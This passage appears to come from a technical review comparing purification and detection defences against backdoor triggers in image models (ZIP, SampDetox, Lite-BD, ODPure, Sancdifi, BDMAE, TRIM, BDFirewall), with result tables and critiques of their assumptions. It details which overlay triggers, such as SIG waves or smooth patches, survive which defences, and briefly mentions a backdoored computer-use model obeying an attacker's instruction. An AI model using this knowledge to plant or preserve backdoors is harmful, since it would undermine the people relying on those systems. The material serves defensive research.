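The choice of diffusion model explains at most part of this. Yang and colleagues gave ZIP the same diffusion models as SampDetox, and Miah and Bi used models trained on the datasets they tested. In both cases ZIP kept the Blended model's CA at about 88%. Li and colleagues used a general model from OpenAI, as ZIP's developers recommend, and CA fell to 77.97%. A poorly matched diffusion model could account for that loss. But Miah and Bi's ASRs for SIG and LF are almost the same as Li and colleagues', so the diffusion model is unlikely to be why these triggers survived in both tests.

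ShrinkPad left LF at 5.33% in Yang and colleagues' test and at 96.8% in Miah and Bi's. Because ShrinkPad has no diffusion model, the difference must come from the trigger, the backdoored classifier or the way each team shrank and padded the images. LF seems to have been much easier to disrupt in Yang and colleagues' tests, whatever the method.

The spread also doesn't look like chance. In Yang and colleagues' tests of ZIP, Blended had an ASR of 8.72%, 8.99% and 9.52% on three datasets, and SIG stayed between 35% and 38%. Li and colleagues found that SIG kept an ASR above 84% on all three of their datasets. On GTSRB, ZIP left Blended with an ASR of 8.99% in Yang and colleagues' test and 77.4% in Miah and Bi's.

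Such differences can reverse the ranking of two defences. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, SampDetox beat ZIP by about 7 points of ASR in Yang and colleagues' test, but ZIP beat SampDetox by 25 points in Li and colleagues' test, and the two were level in Miah and Bi's test. A lead of a few points in one table is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. The finding that ZIP leaves a working SIG backdoor is much better supported, because even the lowest ASR in the three tests is 36.58%.

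ZIP may have an advantage on larger photographs. On Imagenette, Li and colleagues found that ZIP left Blended at 14.42%, compared with 66.44% for SampDetox. It didn't help with the other overlays there, SIG and LF, which both stayed above 90%.

The two teams' tests differ even on which method is faster. In Yang and colleagues' test, ZIP took 13.9 seconds per image, about 28 times as long as SampDetox. In Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 test, ZIP took 1.7 seconds and SampDetox took 6.2. Part of the difference may come from how many steps each team used, since Yang and colleagues cut ZIP's time to 0.35 seconds by running it with DDIM.

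### Shrinking, enlarging and filtering in Lite-BD

Miah and Bi designed Lite-BD to avoid diffusion models. They first tested ten ways of altering an image and then undoing the change, including blurring and sharpening, adding and removing noise, and rotating by 15 degrees and back. In tests with 100 random CIFAR-10 images and five attacks, halving the image's size and enlarging it again reduced ASR the most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening.

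Lite-BD shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which is trained to add plausible detail to small pictures. Miah and Bi tried two such networks, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR. The classifier then labels the enlarged image. If this label differs from the original image's label, Lite-BD treats the difference as a sign that it has disrupted a trigger and keeps the new image.

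If the label stays the same, Lite-BD splits the new image's frequencies into bands, from coarse to fine. It removes one band at a time and runs the classifier on each result. Of the versions that change the label, it chooses the one with the highest-frequency band removed, because this damages the picture least. It then sharpens the edges. If no version changes the label, it returns the original image.

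Miah and Bi tested the two stages separately with Real-ESRGAN on 1,000 images per attack. The table gives ASR except in the last column.

| Attack | Resizing alone | Band filtering alone | Both | PA with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% | 84.5% |
| SIG | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 48.4% |
| LF | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 74.8% |

Band filtering is well suited to removing SIG's trigger, a sine wave, because it has only one frequency, so removing the right band removes nearly all of it. Blended's trigger is a picture that contains many frequencies, so removing one band leaves most of it. Resizing stops Blended, perhaps because the backdoor depends on details that the super-resolution network doesn't restore.

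For SIG, the complete defence did worse than band filtering alone, which had a PA of 63.2%. This may be because the super-resolution network sharpens the stripes and so spreads the wave over several bands, but Miah and Bi do not test this explanation.

Lite-BD's main CIFAR-10 results also differ from its stage test. With Real-ESRGAN, it left Blended at 2.3%, SIG at 35.6% and LF at 1.6%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is only about 1 point either way, which is too small to explain the gaps for SIG and LF, but the random shrinking factor might explain them. With SwinIR, SIG fell to 1.1% but Blended rose to 16.4%, so which network works better depends on the trigger.

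Lite-BD loses less accuracy than ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10. For the Blended model, CA fell from 94.6% before cleaning to 88.5% using Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN and 73.1% using ShrinkPad. On Fashion-MNIST, Lite-BD reduced average CA from 93.7% to 73.4%, while SampDetox kept it at 84.3% and had a higher PA against Blended (77.3%, compared with 61.6% for Lite-BD).

Lite-BD's rule for choosing an image probably contributes to the loss. The rule keeps a filtered version because its label changed. That change is desirable when the image carries a trigger, but it is usually an error when the image is clean and had the right label to begin with. Every filtered version gives a clean image another chance to get a wrong label. The rule also requires repeated queries to the classifier, which Li and colleagues' setting does not allow.

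Lite-BD's clearest advantage is speed. With Real-ESRGAN, it took about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which Miah and Bi calculate is 123 times as fast as SampDetox and 34 times as fast as ZIP. Images with SIG and LF triggers took around 0.11 to 0.12 seconds each, probably because most of them needed band filtering.

### Agreement between many versions

An object detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must find every object in a picture, draw a box around each and label it. A trigger may make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or detect objects that don't exist. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adapts purification to object detection.

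ODPure makes 45 damaged versions of each image by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial snow and contrast changes, at three strengths each. A diffusion-based model restores every version, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. It accepts an object only if its group has at least 10 boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each group. The method assumes that real objects will appear in most versions but the trigger will work in only some.

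Zeng and colleagues tested two detectors on two collections of photographs, with a checkerboard patch as the trigger. Cleaning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 1.5% and 17.4% for attacks that made the detector mislabel objects, to between 18.9% and 28.0% for those that made it miss objects, and to zero for those that made it detect objects that weren't there. Mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects, was never more than 2.7 points below the clean baseline after cleaning. In seven of the twelve tests it was higher than the baseline, perhaps because the restorer also repaired flaws in the original photographs.

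ZIP stopped the trigger almost as well as ODPure in the one setting where the two were compared. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.8% after ZIP and 1.5% after ODPure. But the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was only 30.6% after ZIP, compared with 52.0% after ODPure. Detectors need sharp edges to place their boxes, and a diffusion model guided by a blurred image may draw those edges in slightly wrong places.

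The repair step matters more than the number of corruptions. In a test with missing objects on COCO, one kind of blur followed by repair left an ASR of 30.0%, and using all 45 versions with repair reduced it only to 25.4%. With all 45 versions but no repair, the ASR was 94.5%. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, nearly all of it for the repairs.

None of these triggers covers the whole image, but one test is still relevant to smooth overlays. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with a plain white patch, ASR after cleaning rose to between 24.4% and 72.6%. For invented objects, where both patches measured 15 × 15 pixels and only the pattern differed, ASR rose from zero to between 37.0% and 57.0%. They suggest that the corruptions damage a patch without texture less, and that the restorer may treat what remains as part of the scene. A smooth overlay could survive for the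 same reasons. If it survived in enough of the versions, agreement between them would confirm the attacker's result.

### Shared attacks and tuned settings

Papers that use the same named attacks are easier to compare, but their tests can still differ, as ShrinkPad's two results for LF show. The best comparisons are within one paper, where researchers test every defence on the same backdoored model, though the results still depend on how well they set up their competitors' methods.

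Miah and Bi report that Lite-BD had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on GTSRB, at 20.0% with Real-ESRGAN, but their table lists ShrinkPad at 17.3%. ShrinkPad's lower ASR has no practical value because the method also reduced average clean accuracy (CA) to 8.2%.

Another problem is that researchers sometimes choose a method's settings using the attacks they later test it on. Yang and colleagues chose SampDetox's 20 and 120 steps from experiments on the same ten CIFAR-10 attacks as in their main results. Miah and Bi chose resizing for Lite-BD because it worked well against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BPP, which are half of the attacks they later tested. This does not seem to have improved Lite-BD's average result on CIFAR-10. With Real-ESRGAN, ASR averaged 9.4% for those five attacks and 5.0% for the other five, and SIG accounts for most of the higher figure.

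Tuning a defense to known triggers can still hide its weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues developed their argument for ODPure with a checkerboard, whose fine pattern is easy to disrupt. They found the problem with smooth triggers only later, when they tested a white patch. To run a similar check on whole-image overlays, researchers would fix all settings, then vary the wavelength of SIG's stripes and the coarseness of Blended's picture. Lite-BD would be useful to test this way because a pattern made of two or three separate waves might survive the removal of any single frequency band.

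## Comparative tests: locating the trigger before removing it

ShrinkPad, ZIP and the global pass treat every part of an image alike, so a treatment strong enough to remove a trigger also damages the picture around it. Some defences first try to locate the trigger and then treat mainly that area. This works well on patches but is harder with an overlay, which covers the whole image, and the results for overlays range from a large improvement to none.

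### Comparing an image with its cleaned version

SampDetox's second stage compares the input with the image that the global pass produced. For each pixel, it computes the SSIM between the small blocks centred there in the two images, which gives a map of how much the pass changed each spot. It then adds noise to the cleaned image, with more steps where the two images differ more, up to 120. If the number of steps is 120 × (1 − SSIM), a pixel with an SSIM of 0.5 gets 60 steps and a pixel whose blocks are identical gets none.

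The denoiser runs from step 120 down to step 1 and starts changing each pixel once the step number drops below that pixel's own number of steps. Pixels without added noise never change, so the denoiser can rebuild the rest from intact surroundings.

Yang and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies 120 by the SSIM, which would add the most noise where the images agree. This is almost certainly a mistake. The global pass changes clean images only slightly, so the printed version would give them nearly 120 steps everywhere. Just 40 steps across the whole image lowered CA by 8 points, but turning on the second stage lowered it very little.

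### Theorem 4.2 and its assumptions

Yang and colleagues justify the comparison with a second theorem. It states that noising and denoising a triggered image x changes the triggered region more, per pixel, than a clean region:

‖Rₚ(x̂) − Rₚ(x)‖² / n₁ > ‖R_c(x̂) − R_c(x)‖² / n₂

Here x̂ is the denoised image, Rₚ and R_c select the triggered and clean regions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pixels in those regions.

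The proof treats denoising as a single step, in which the network θ estimates the noise z, subtracts the estimate and rescales the image. Inserting the forward formula gives

x̂ − x = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ) · (z − θ(xₜ, t))

so the change in a pixel is proportional to the network's error about the noise there. From their assumption that the network has never seen the trigger, Yang and colleagues infer that its error is larger on trigger pixels than on clean ones. From there the theorem follows at once. Nearly everything therefore depends on the inference, which they do not prove.

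It is easy to think of cases where it fails. A plain white patch may be new to the network, but a flat area is simple to denoise because it contains nothing that resembles noise. Grass and fur are familiar but hard to restore exactly, so the clean grass could change more than the patch. A smooth wave may also be easier to restore than the texture it covers. (Another step in the proof, that the network estimates light noise more accurately than heavy noise, is usually the wrong way round, but the theorem doesn't need it.)

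The theorem also requires a clean region for comparison, and a whole-image overlay leaves none. The algorithm can still run, because it sets each pixel's noise from that pixel's SSIM without comparing regions. Its usefulness in practice depends on whether the global pass changes an image with an overlay more than it changes a clean image.

It is also difficult to find residue with this map, because the map shows where the pass changed the image, not what the pass left behind. If an overlay came through intact, the SSIM would be 1 everywhere and the second stage would add no noise. The second stage can only find a trigger that the first stage has already altered to some extent.

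### The gain on SIG

The second stage still made a large difference against SIG in Yang and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, it cut ASR from 92.33% after the global pass to 11.03% and raised PA from 9.48% to 65.06%. The complete defence left similar ASRs on GTSRB (10.85%) and Tiny-ImageNet (8.74%). CA for the SIG model on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, from 83.10% to 83.71%, so the clean images can't have received much extra noise. The map seems to have distinguished images with the wave from images without it. Average SSIM values for the two groups would confirm this, but Yang and colleagues show only example pictures of the triggers they located.

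The treatment was probably heavy and spread over much of the picture. After cleaning, PA for SIG was below CA by 19 points on CIFAR-10, 29 on GTSRB and 17 on Tiny-ImageNet. The BadNets patch had no such gap on CIFAR-10. Some of the backdoor also remained. If the remaining errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, ASR would be about 4% by chance on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on GTSRB.

Without denoising in either stage, SIG had an ASR of 15.89% and a PA of 17.16%. Enough noise can therefore stop SIG's wave, even though the simple noising defence in the same paper failed to. The second stage makes it possible to reserve such heavy noise for images that seem to need it.

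Yang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of steps in the second stage and report averages over the attacks they call visible. ASR fell from 30.07% at 40 steps to 2.34% at 120 and then stayed level, while PA peaked at 85.22% at 120 steps and dropped to 77.03% at 250. CA stayed near 92% throughout. These averages don't fit the main results, where the five models' CA averages only 89.1% with no defence and their ASR averages 3.60% at the same setting. The experiment may have used other models or fewer attacks, so it is unreliable evidence of how SIG itself responds.

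Both reruns of SampDetox by other teams showed a smaller gain, and a stronger wave could be part of the reason. SSIM divides by the variance within each block, which a stronger wave increases, so the same small denoising error lowers the SSIM less. A strong wave might therefore be harder both to remove and to find.

### Saliency maps in Sancdifi

SampDetox never queries the classifier, so it can't determine whether a region that changed influences the prediction. Defences that query the classifier can test for this influence directly. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sancdifi, which hides random parts of an image 2,000 times and records how the model's class probabilities change. The averages form a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much a class depends on it.

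Sancdifi makes a map for each of the five most probable classes and selects the top 5% of pixels in each, so it selects at most a quarter of the image. On CIFAR images, it runs 300 of 1,000 diffusion steps on those pixels while keeping the rest of the image fixed. It then runs 100 steps on the remaining pixels.

The saliency map is very useful for a patch trigger, because a 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR image and is usually the most salient thing in it. On CIFAR-100, 300 diffusion steps over the whole image lowered the BadNets model's CA by 47 points. Sancdifi lowered it by 10 points in one of May and colleagues' tables and by 18 in another, with an ASR of 1% or less.

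They also tested "Invisible BadNet", a faint trigger that extends over the whole image, on CIFAR-100. The table shows what the second pass contributed.

| Second pass | ASR | Loss of CA in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1 |
| 100 steps | 20% | 5 |
| 150 steps | 3% | 15 |

Treating only the salient pixels left the attack largely effective, presumably because most of the pattern lay outside them. Most of the defence's effect came from the second pass, which covers everything the map did not select. May and colleagues included it as a safeguard against whole-image triggers. With the usual linear schedule, 100 steps add noise of about 41 grey levels, around eight times as much as SampDetox's global pass. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a heavy pass can stop a faint overlay, with some loss of accuracy, than to the claim that saliency can locate one.

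### Masked reconstructions in BDMAE

BDMAE, from Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. It divides the image into a grid of 14 × 14 squares, hides a random 75% of them, and lets the network reconstruct what is missing. After many rounds with different masks, each square has two trigger scores:

- The image-based score is 1 minus the SSIM between the original square and its reconstruction, averaged over repeated rounds. A patch has nothing to do with its surroundings, so the network is unlikely to reproduce it.
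- The label-based score is high if the model's label often changed when the mask covered that square.

The first score works better for large, complex triggers and the second for small ones. BDMAE then refines both scores by covering a group of suspicious squares, preferably adjacent ones, and querying the model again. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the covered squares and lowers those of the other suspicious squares. Otherwise, it does the opposite. After ten refinements, it averages the two scores and replaces the squares above a threshold with reconstructions. If more than 25% of the squares qualify, it raises the threshold, since a trigger should not dominate the image.

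With local triggers on CIFAR-10, BDMAE raised PA from 0.9% to 90.8% and lowered CA by less than 1 point. Sun and colleagues say they designed it for triggers that occupy a small area, and suggest transforming the image first if the trigger covers all of it. They tested an attack called Blended, but its trigger is a faint noise patch in the lower right corner, so the results don't show how well BDMAE handles the Blended attack that mixes a picture into the whole image.

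Yang and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10 against true overlays, with BadNets for comparison.

| Defence | BadNets: ASR | SIG: ASR | SIG: PA | Blended: ASR | Blended: PA | LF: ASR | LF: PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sancdifi | 1.92% | 29.58% | 43.73% | 15.06% | 51.12% | 16.57% | 49.95% |
| BDMAE | 2.32% | 96.65% | 10.08% | 96.46% | 14.88% | 80.97% | 13.63% |
| SampDetox | 2.11% | 11.03% | 65.06% | 1.96% | 86.65% | 3.02% | 87.40% |

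BDMAE removed the patch but left SIG and Blended almost fully effective, and its results on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet were nearly the same. This is expected from its design, because at least three quarters of the squares keep their original content, including the overlay. The reconstructed squares may also contain the overlay, since the network fills them in from visible squares that carry the same pattern, and a regular wave is easy to continue. The label-based score also doesn't single out any square, because every mask hides about the same share of an overlay.

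Sancdifi did better on the overlays, probably because of its second pass, but it lowered CA by 14 to 16 points for these three models. May and colleagues report a loss of 2 points on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, where Yang and colleagues measured 15, so Sancdifi might have performed better with a different set-up.

### Testing one region at a time with TRIM

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's TRIM uses a general segmentation model, Segment Anything, to split the image into regions that match objects and parts of objects. It skips regions that cover more than 25% of the image, as these are probably the main object or the background. It then paints over each remaining region separately, using the surroundings as a guide, and queries the classifier. If the label changes, it flags the region. Finally, it repaints all flagged regions together in the original image.

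In one example, a yellow square made the classifier label a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. Painting over the cassette door, a computer mouse and several other objects did not change the label, but painting over the square corrected it.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77% and kept CA at 85.83%, about 6 points below its level without a defence. It was weakest against the input-aware attack, where ASR remained at 16.34%. That attack gives each image its own trigger pattern, so stored examples of earlier triggers help little.

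With TRIM, Blended has an ASR of only 6.13% on CIFAR-10 and 6.12% on ImageNet-10, but these figures are not evidence that TRIM removes whole-image triggers. The table's caption gives the trigger size as 3 × 3 pixels, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not describe a blended pattern that covers the image. They also did not test SIG or LF.

There are good reasons to doubt that TRIM would work against an overlay trigger. The TRIM paper acknowledges that the method can miss triggers that work together if removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. This problem is likely to be severe for an overlay, because painting over one region leaves the pattern everywhere else. TRIM did reduce the attack success rate of a distributed trigger, made of several separate pieces, from 88.21% to 2.03%, but losing some of those pieces can be enough to break the backdoor.

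Allowing TRIM to repaint more of the image doesn't look promising either. In a test on ImageNet-10 with a 24 × 24 pixel patch, CA was 79.11% without a defence. Raising the setting that controls how much TRIM may repaint from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced CA from 78.5% to 38.2% and increased ASR from 3.6% to 12.1%. A large region often contains the object the classifier is meant to recognise, so painting over it changes the predicted label whether or not there is a trigger.

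### Detection without removal

A defender might settle for knowing that an image carries a trigger, without locating or removing it. *STEP* (2026), a study of speech models, defines such a detector as a function D(x, f) that equals 1 if the input x carries a trigger for the model f and 0 otherwise. The detector judges each input separately at the time of use and doesn't alter the model. The measures that matter are the share of triggered inputs it flags and the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake.

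One possible sign of a trigger is a label that changes after cleaning. Published accuracies give a rough estimate of how often this would happen with a global pass. In Yang and colleagues' tests, at least 97% of Blended images lost the target label after the pass, but at most 8% of SIG images could have lost it. In Li and colleagues' test of Blended, the figure would be about 47%. The label stays the same when the residue still triggers the backdoor, so this check identifies images that cleaning has fixed and is of little use for finding those where it failed.

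The false alarms are not negligible. Clean accuracy for Yang and colleagues' Blended model fell from 93.85% to 88.65% after the pass, so the label changed for at least 5.2% of clean images. If 10 of 1,000 images carried the trigger, the detector would flag those 10 along with 51 or more harmless ones.

The opposite sign is a label that stays the same when it should change. STRIP, an older detector, mixes the input with other images, and SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values. Both treat an unusually stable prediction as suspicious, because a strong trigger can dominate the prediction despite these changes. SIG seems to behave this way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, over 90% of SIG images kept the target label under the heavy noise, compared with only about a quarter of Blended images.

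Noise affects the two overlays in opposite ways, so an alarm for stable labels would catch SIG and miss most of Blended, and an alarm for changed labels would do the reverse. A single noisy copy is not enough in any case, because the SIG model's CA with and without the noise implies that at least 45% of its clean images also kept their label. Testing each image at several noise levels would show more about how it responds but would require more queries.

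ODPure also looks for unstable predictions, by comparing many restored copies of an image. Zeng and colleagues base it on the view that triggers are high-frequency artefacts the restorer has never learned. That view fits checkerboard triggers well but not smooth waves.

A trace of a trigger might also be detectable when it is too weak to set off the backdoor. *IDEA* (2026) accidentally tested this on a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, using a trigger overlay blended into the screenshot. In one run, the images had not been resized as they were in training, and the model followed the attacker's instruction in none of 1,000 triggered steps. Even so, 12.9% of those steps passed the detector's first gate, compared with 4.3% of clean steps. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 7.3% of the triggered steps.

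The overlay evidently still affected how the model reached its decision. That is encouraging for detecting residue, but the signal was faint, and more than nine in ten triggered steps raised no alarm. None of the attacks worked, so the run gives no detection rate for working attacks. It also used an unusual kind of model, and resizing may weaken a trigger differently than a diffusion model does.

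Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report detection figures for TRIM on an image classifier. Its detection accuracy was above 82% for BadNets and between about 80% and 94% for a physical-style patch. In tests of four other attacks, its false positive rate was between 2.92% and 6.19%. None of these attacks is a whole-image overlay. False alarms do less harm in TRIM than in a detector that rejects images, because TRIM repaints one region of the image and still gives the user an answer.

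### The cost of queries

Like Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues object to the cost of queries, and they name Sancdifi and BDMAE as methods that need many. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per prediction, Sancdifi's 2,000 masked copies would cost $2 for every image, whether or not it carried a trigger. Sancdifi also needs class probabilities, which some services don't return, while BDMAE and TRIM need only the label.

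Running time is a weaker objection. On Yang and colleagues' machine, Sancdifi took 0.45 seconds per image, BDMAE 0.47 and SampDetox 0.50. Only the DDIM version of SampDetox was clearly faster, at 0.07 seconds. However, the classifier in these tests was small and ran locally, and thousands of calls to a remote service would take longer.

Sun and colleagues reduce the search by scoring 196 squares instead of individual pixels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy address the objection with a cache in TRIM, which stores a numerical description of every region it has tested. If a new region is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the earlier result without repainting or querying. After 1,000 images, only 10.23% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10 still needed repainting. An ImageNet-10 image has about 50 regions, so at the same assumed price the cost would fall from 5 cents to about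 1.4 cents per image.

If TRIM wrongly judges a region harmless, its cache will cause it to accept similar regions in later images without testing them. This could happen often with an overlay trigger, because removing a single region may leave the label unchanged, and TRIM would then store parts of the trigger as harmless.

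## Comparative tests: estimating a semi-visible trigger and subtracting it

BDFirewall, the defence of Li and colleagues, estimates the pattern that the attacker mixed into the image and subtracts it, without needing to locate an overlay. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of both Blended and SIG to below 5%, although about a quarter of the triggered images still got a wrong label.

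### Three stages

The first stage removes patches. A segmentation network labels each pixel as part of the original picture or not, and a second network repaints those that are not. Li and colleagues train both on clean images onto which they paste random triangles, squares and circles filled with mosaics, noise or plain colours. Used alone, this stage cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.92% and gave a PA of 90.67%. The ASR was still 99.43% for Blended and 99.92% for SIG, since neither attack uses a patch.

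The second stage estimates an overlay and subtracts it. The third is SampDetox's global pass.

Li and colleagues put the patch stage first because the other two stages alter the whole image and could soften the sharp edges that reveal a patch. They put subtraction before the pass because they expect noise to mix the pattern more thoroughly with the image.

### Training a network to output the pattern

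Denoising networks usually treat the picture as the signal and everything else as noise. Li and colleagues instead treat the picture as noise and the faint trigger pattern as the signal to recover. They do this because ordinary pictures have much in common, while an attacker can choose almost any pattern.

They start with clean images from a surrogate dataset, which stands in for the training data they can't see. For each clean image x they make up a pattern Δ of the same size, consisting of coloured shapes on a random background, and mix the two:

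x_mix = (1 − w) · x + w · Δ

The ratio w is a random number between 0.1 and 0.4. The network, g, is a U-Net, which compresses an image in several steps and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Two losses tell it what to output:

L_pattern = ‖Δ − g(x_mix)‖₂

L_clean = ‖g(x)‖₂

The first is small when the network reproduces the pattern from a mixed image. The second is small when it outputs nothing, a black image, for a clean one. Li and colleagues found that these two alone still let the network confuse clean and mixed images, so they added a contrastive loss on the features in the middle of the network. Writing h_mix, h_Δ and h_x for the features of the mixed image, the pattern and the clean image, it is

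L_contrast = exp(h_mix · h_Δ / τ) / (exp(h_mix · h_Δ / τ) + exp(h_mix · h_x / τ))

where τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Training lowers a weighted sum of the three losses.

Minimizing the contrastive loss as printed seems to have the opposite of the intended effect. The fraction is close to 1 when the mixed image's features resemble the pattern's and close to 0 when they resemble the clean image's, so lowering it would make mixed and clean images harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues probably omitted the negative logarithm that such losses usually apply to this fraction.

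Treating the pattern as signal and the picture as noise may also matter less than it sounds, because a network that can isolate the pattern has in effect isolated the picture too. Whichever one is treated as noise, the network's ability to recognise a pattern still depends on the patterns in its training data.

### A one-pixel subtraction

To clean an image x′, BDFirewall computes

x′ − g(x′)

In the earlier example, blending in a pattern value of 50 at a ratio of 0.2 turns a pixel of 200 into 170. If the network output the full pattern, which is the target in the first loss as written, subtraction would give 170 − 50 = 120, further from 200 than the triggered pixel was. It would also leave a negative copy of the pattern at four times the strength at which it was blended in.

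In practice the network must therefore output something closer to w · Δ, which is 10 here. It appears to do so, since Li and colleagues had to brighten the estimated patterns threefold in their pictures to make them easy to see. Subtracting 10 gives 160, which removes the pattern but leaves the pixel 40 levels too dark, because subtraction doesn't restore the fifth of the original brightness that blending removed.

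Dividing by 0.8 would restore both brightness and contrast, but BDFirewall has no such step, and the defender doesn't know the blend ratio. At a ratio of 0.4, the top of the training range, even a perfect estimate would leave the first pixel at 120. One remedy, which needs no new training data, would be to train the network to output the whole change, w(Δ − x). At a ratio of 0.2, that change is −30 for the first pixel, and subtracting it from 170 gives the original 200.

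SIG differs because it adds a wave without diluting the picture, so subtracting a perfect estimate would restore the original except where pixels had been clipped at the limits of the scale. But the estimate would have to be negative in the dark stripes, and the made-up patterns are presumably ordinary images without negative values. A network limited to positive outputs can only flatten the wave by cutting the bright stripes down to the level of the dark ones. For a wave of strength 40, the brightest stripes would lose 80 levels and the whole picture would end up 40 levels darker than the original. Li and colleagues also estimate that removing such a wave takes a change of about 80 levels.

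### What subtraction leaves for the global pass

The table shows the results of subtraction and the pass, separately and together, in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The last two rows also include patch removal, which hardly affects overlays.

| Treatment | Blended: ASR | Blended: PA | SIG: ASR | SIG: PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global pass only | 53.14% | 39.35% | 98.88% | 1.00% |
| Subtraction only | 26.14% | 70.21% | 14.94% | 71.84% |
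| Subtraction, then pass | 4.03% | 74.43% | 2.71% | 74.53% |
| Patch removal, subtraction, pass | 4.01% | 74.69% | 1.95% | 74.71% |
| Patch removal, pass, subtraction | 26.32% | 52.54% | 26.00% | 57.74% |

About a quarter of the images are still misclassified after subtraction and the pass. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, nearly 3% of the images would land in the target class by chance. The rate for SIG is at or below that level, and the rate for Blended is only slightly above it.

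PA improved much less than ASR. Adding the pass after subtraction lowered Blended's ASR by 22 points but raised PA by only 4, and the share of images given a label that was neither the attacker's target nor correct grew from under 4% to more than 21%. For SIG, ASR fell by 12 points and PA rose by fewer than 3. Most of the images that were no longer classified as the attacker's target were therefore still misclassified.

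Some of this is damage that the pass ordinarily does, which lowered PA by 4 points on BadNets images after patch removal. The rest may come from images where the network estimated the pattern badly. Those images are the most likely to keep setting off the backdoor after subtraction and to have lost part of the picture.

It isn't obvious why the pass works so well on the remainder when it fails against the full wave. In the worked example for a wave of strength 20, the wave was about 60 times as strong as the noise at its own frequency after 20 steps. Subtraction would have to remove about 98% of the wave for the noise to match what was left. The remainder may instead consist of fine errors in the estimate, which noise disrupts easily, or it may be so weak that the classifier was already close to ignoring it. Li and colleagues knew the true pattern in their experiments, so they could have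 checked this, but they don't report how far their estimates were from it. They do show estimates in which the Hello Kitty picture and the stripes are recognisable, so the network evidently finds the overlays and doesn't just damage the image.

Used alone, subtraction also weakened triggers it was not meant for, reducing BPP from 99.77% to 76.04% and WaNet from 89.71% to 59.73%. Li and colleagues explain that the network never outputs a perfectly black image, and that the small errors disturb faint triggers. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't account for why both attacks were nearly as effective as without any defence when patch removal was also switched on.

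### Does the pass make subtraction harder?

Li and colleagues ran the three stages in all six possible orders. In the three orders with the pass before subtraction, Blended ended between 26.21% and 26.38% and SIG between 25.35% and 26.00%. In the other three orders, neither attack exceeded 4.84%.

They conclude that the pass blends the trigger's features further into the picture's, so the network can no longer separate them. The data clearly show that the order matters, but show less clearly why.

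For Blended, subtraction without a pass left 26.14%, almost exactly the same as subtraction after a pass. If the pass had made the pattern much harder to separate, one might expect subtraction after it to leave more, but the pass also weakens the backdoor by itself, so the two effects could have cancelled. A simpler reading is that subtraction leaves about the same amount of working trigger either way, and that the pass helps only when it comes last and can act on what remains.

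SIG fits Li and colleagues' explanation better, since its ASR rose from 14.94% with subtraction alone to 26.00% when the pass was applied first. PA also fell by about 18 points for Blended and 14 for SIG, far more than the pass normally lowers it, which suggests that something went wrong in the subtraction itself.

The network may instead have failed because it treated unfamiliar texture as part of a pattern. Li and colleagues trained it on mixtures of patterns and untouched photographs, but a global pass smooths images slightly. Retraining the network on images that had already gone through the pass would show whether the order itself is the problem. Running the pass both before and after subtraction would show how much of the benefit comes just from having it last.

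The order also matters for patches. Running the pass before patch removal raised the ASR of BadNets from 2.38% to between 24.95% and 33.28%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pass smoothing the patch's edges.

### The quarter of images that stay wrong

A classifier that is more accurate on clean images doesn't recover many more of the triggered ones. Li and colleagues tested the complete defence on four classifier designs. The most accurate on clean images was a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network.

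| Classifier | Blended: CA | Blended: PA | Blended: ASR | SIG: CA | SIG: PA | SIG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 88.52% | 74.69% | 4.01% | 87.78% | 74.71% | 1.95% |
| PreActResNet-34 | 90.12% | 75.62% | 4.61% | 88.67% | 72.33% | 1.96% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.98% | 68.93% | 4.96% | 78.31% | 69.93% | 1.02% |
| ViT | 94.80% | 75.42% | 6.43% | 94.79% | 75.86% | 6.89% |

The transformer's accuracy was about 6 points higher than PreActResNet-18's on the clean Blended-model images, but less than 1 point higher on the triggered ones. This suggests that the cleaned images have lost information that no classifier can recover. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the loss to the overlay, which disturbs the image, and to reconstruction, which loses more information.

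Lower contrast is unlikely to be the whole cause. Blending reduces contrast by a fifth whether or not the pattern is subtracted afterwards. When Li and colleagues ran the pass alone, 84% of the Blended images that escaped the target label were classified correctly, compared with 78% after the complete defence. The darkening may contribute, and so may trigger estimates that include parts of the picture.

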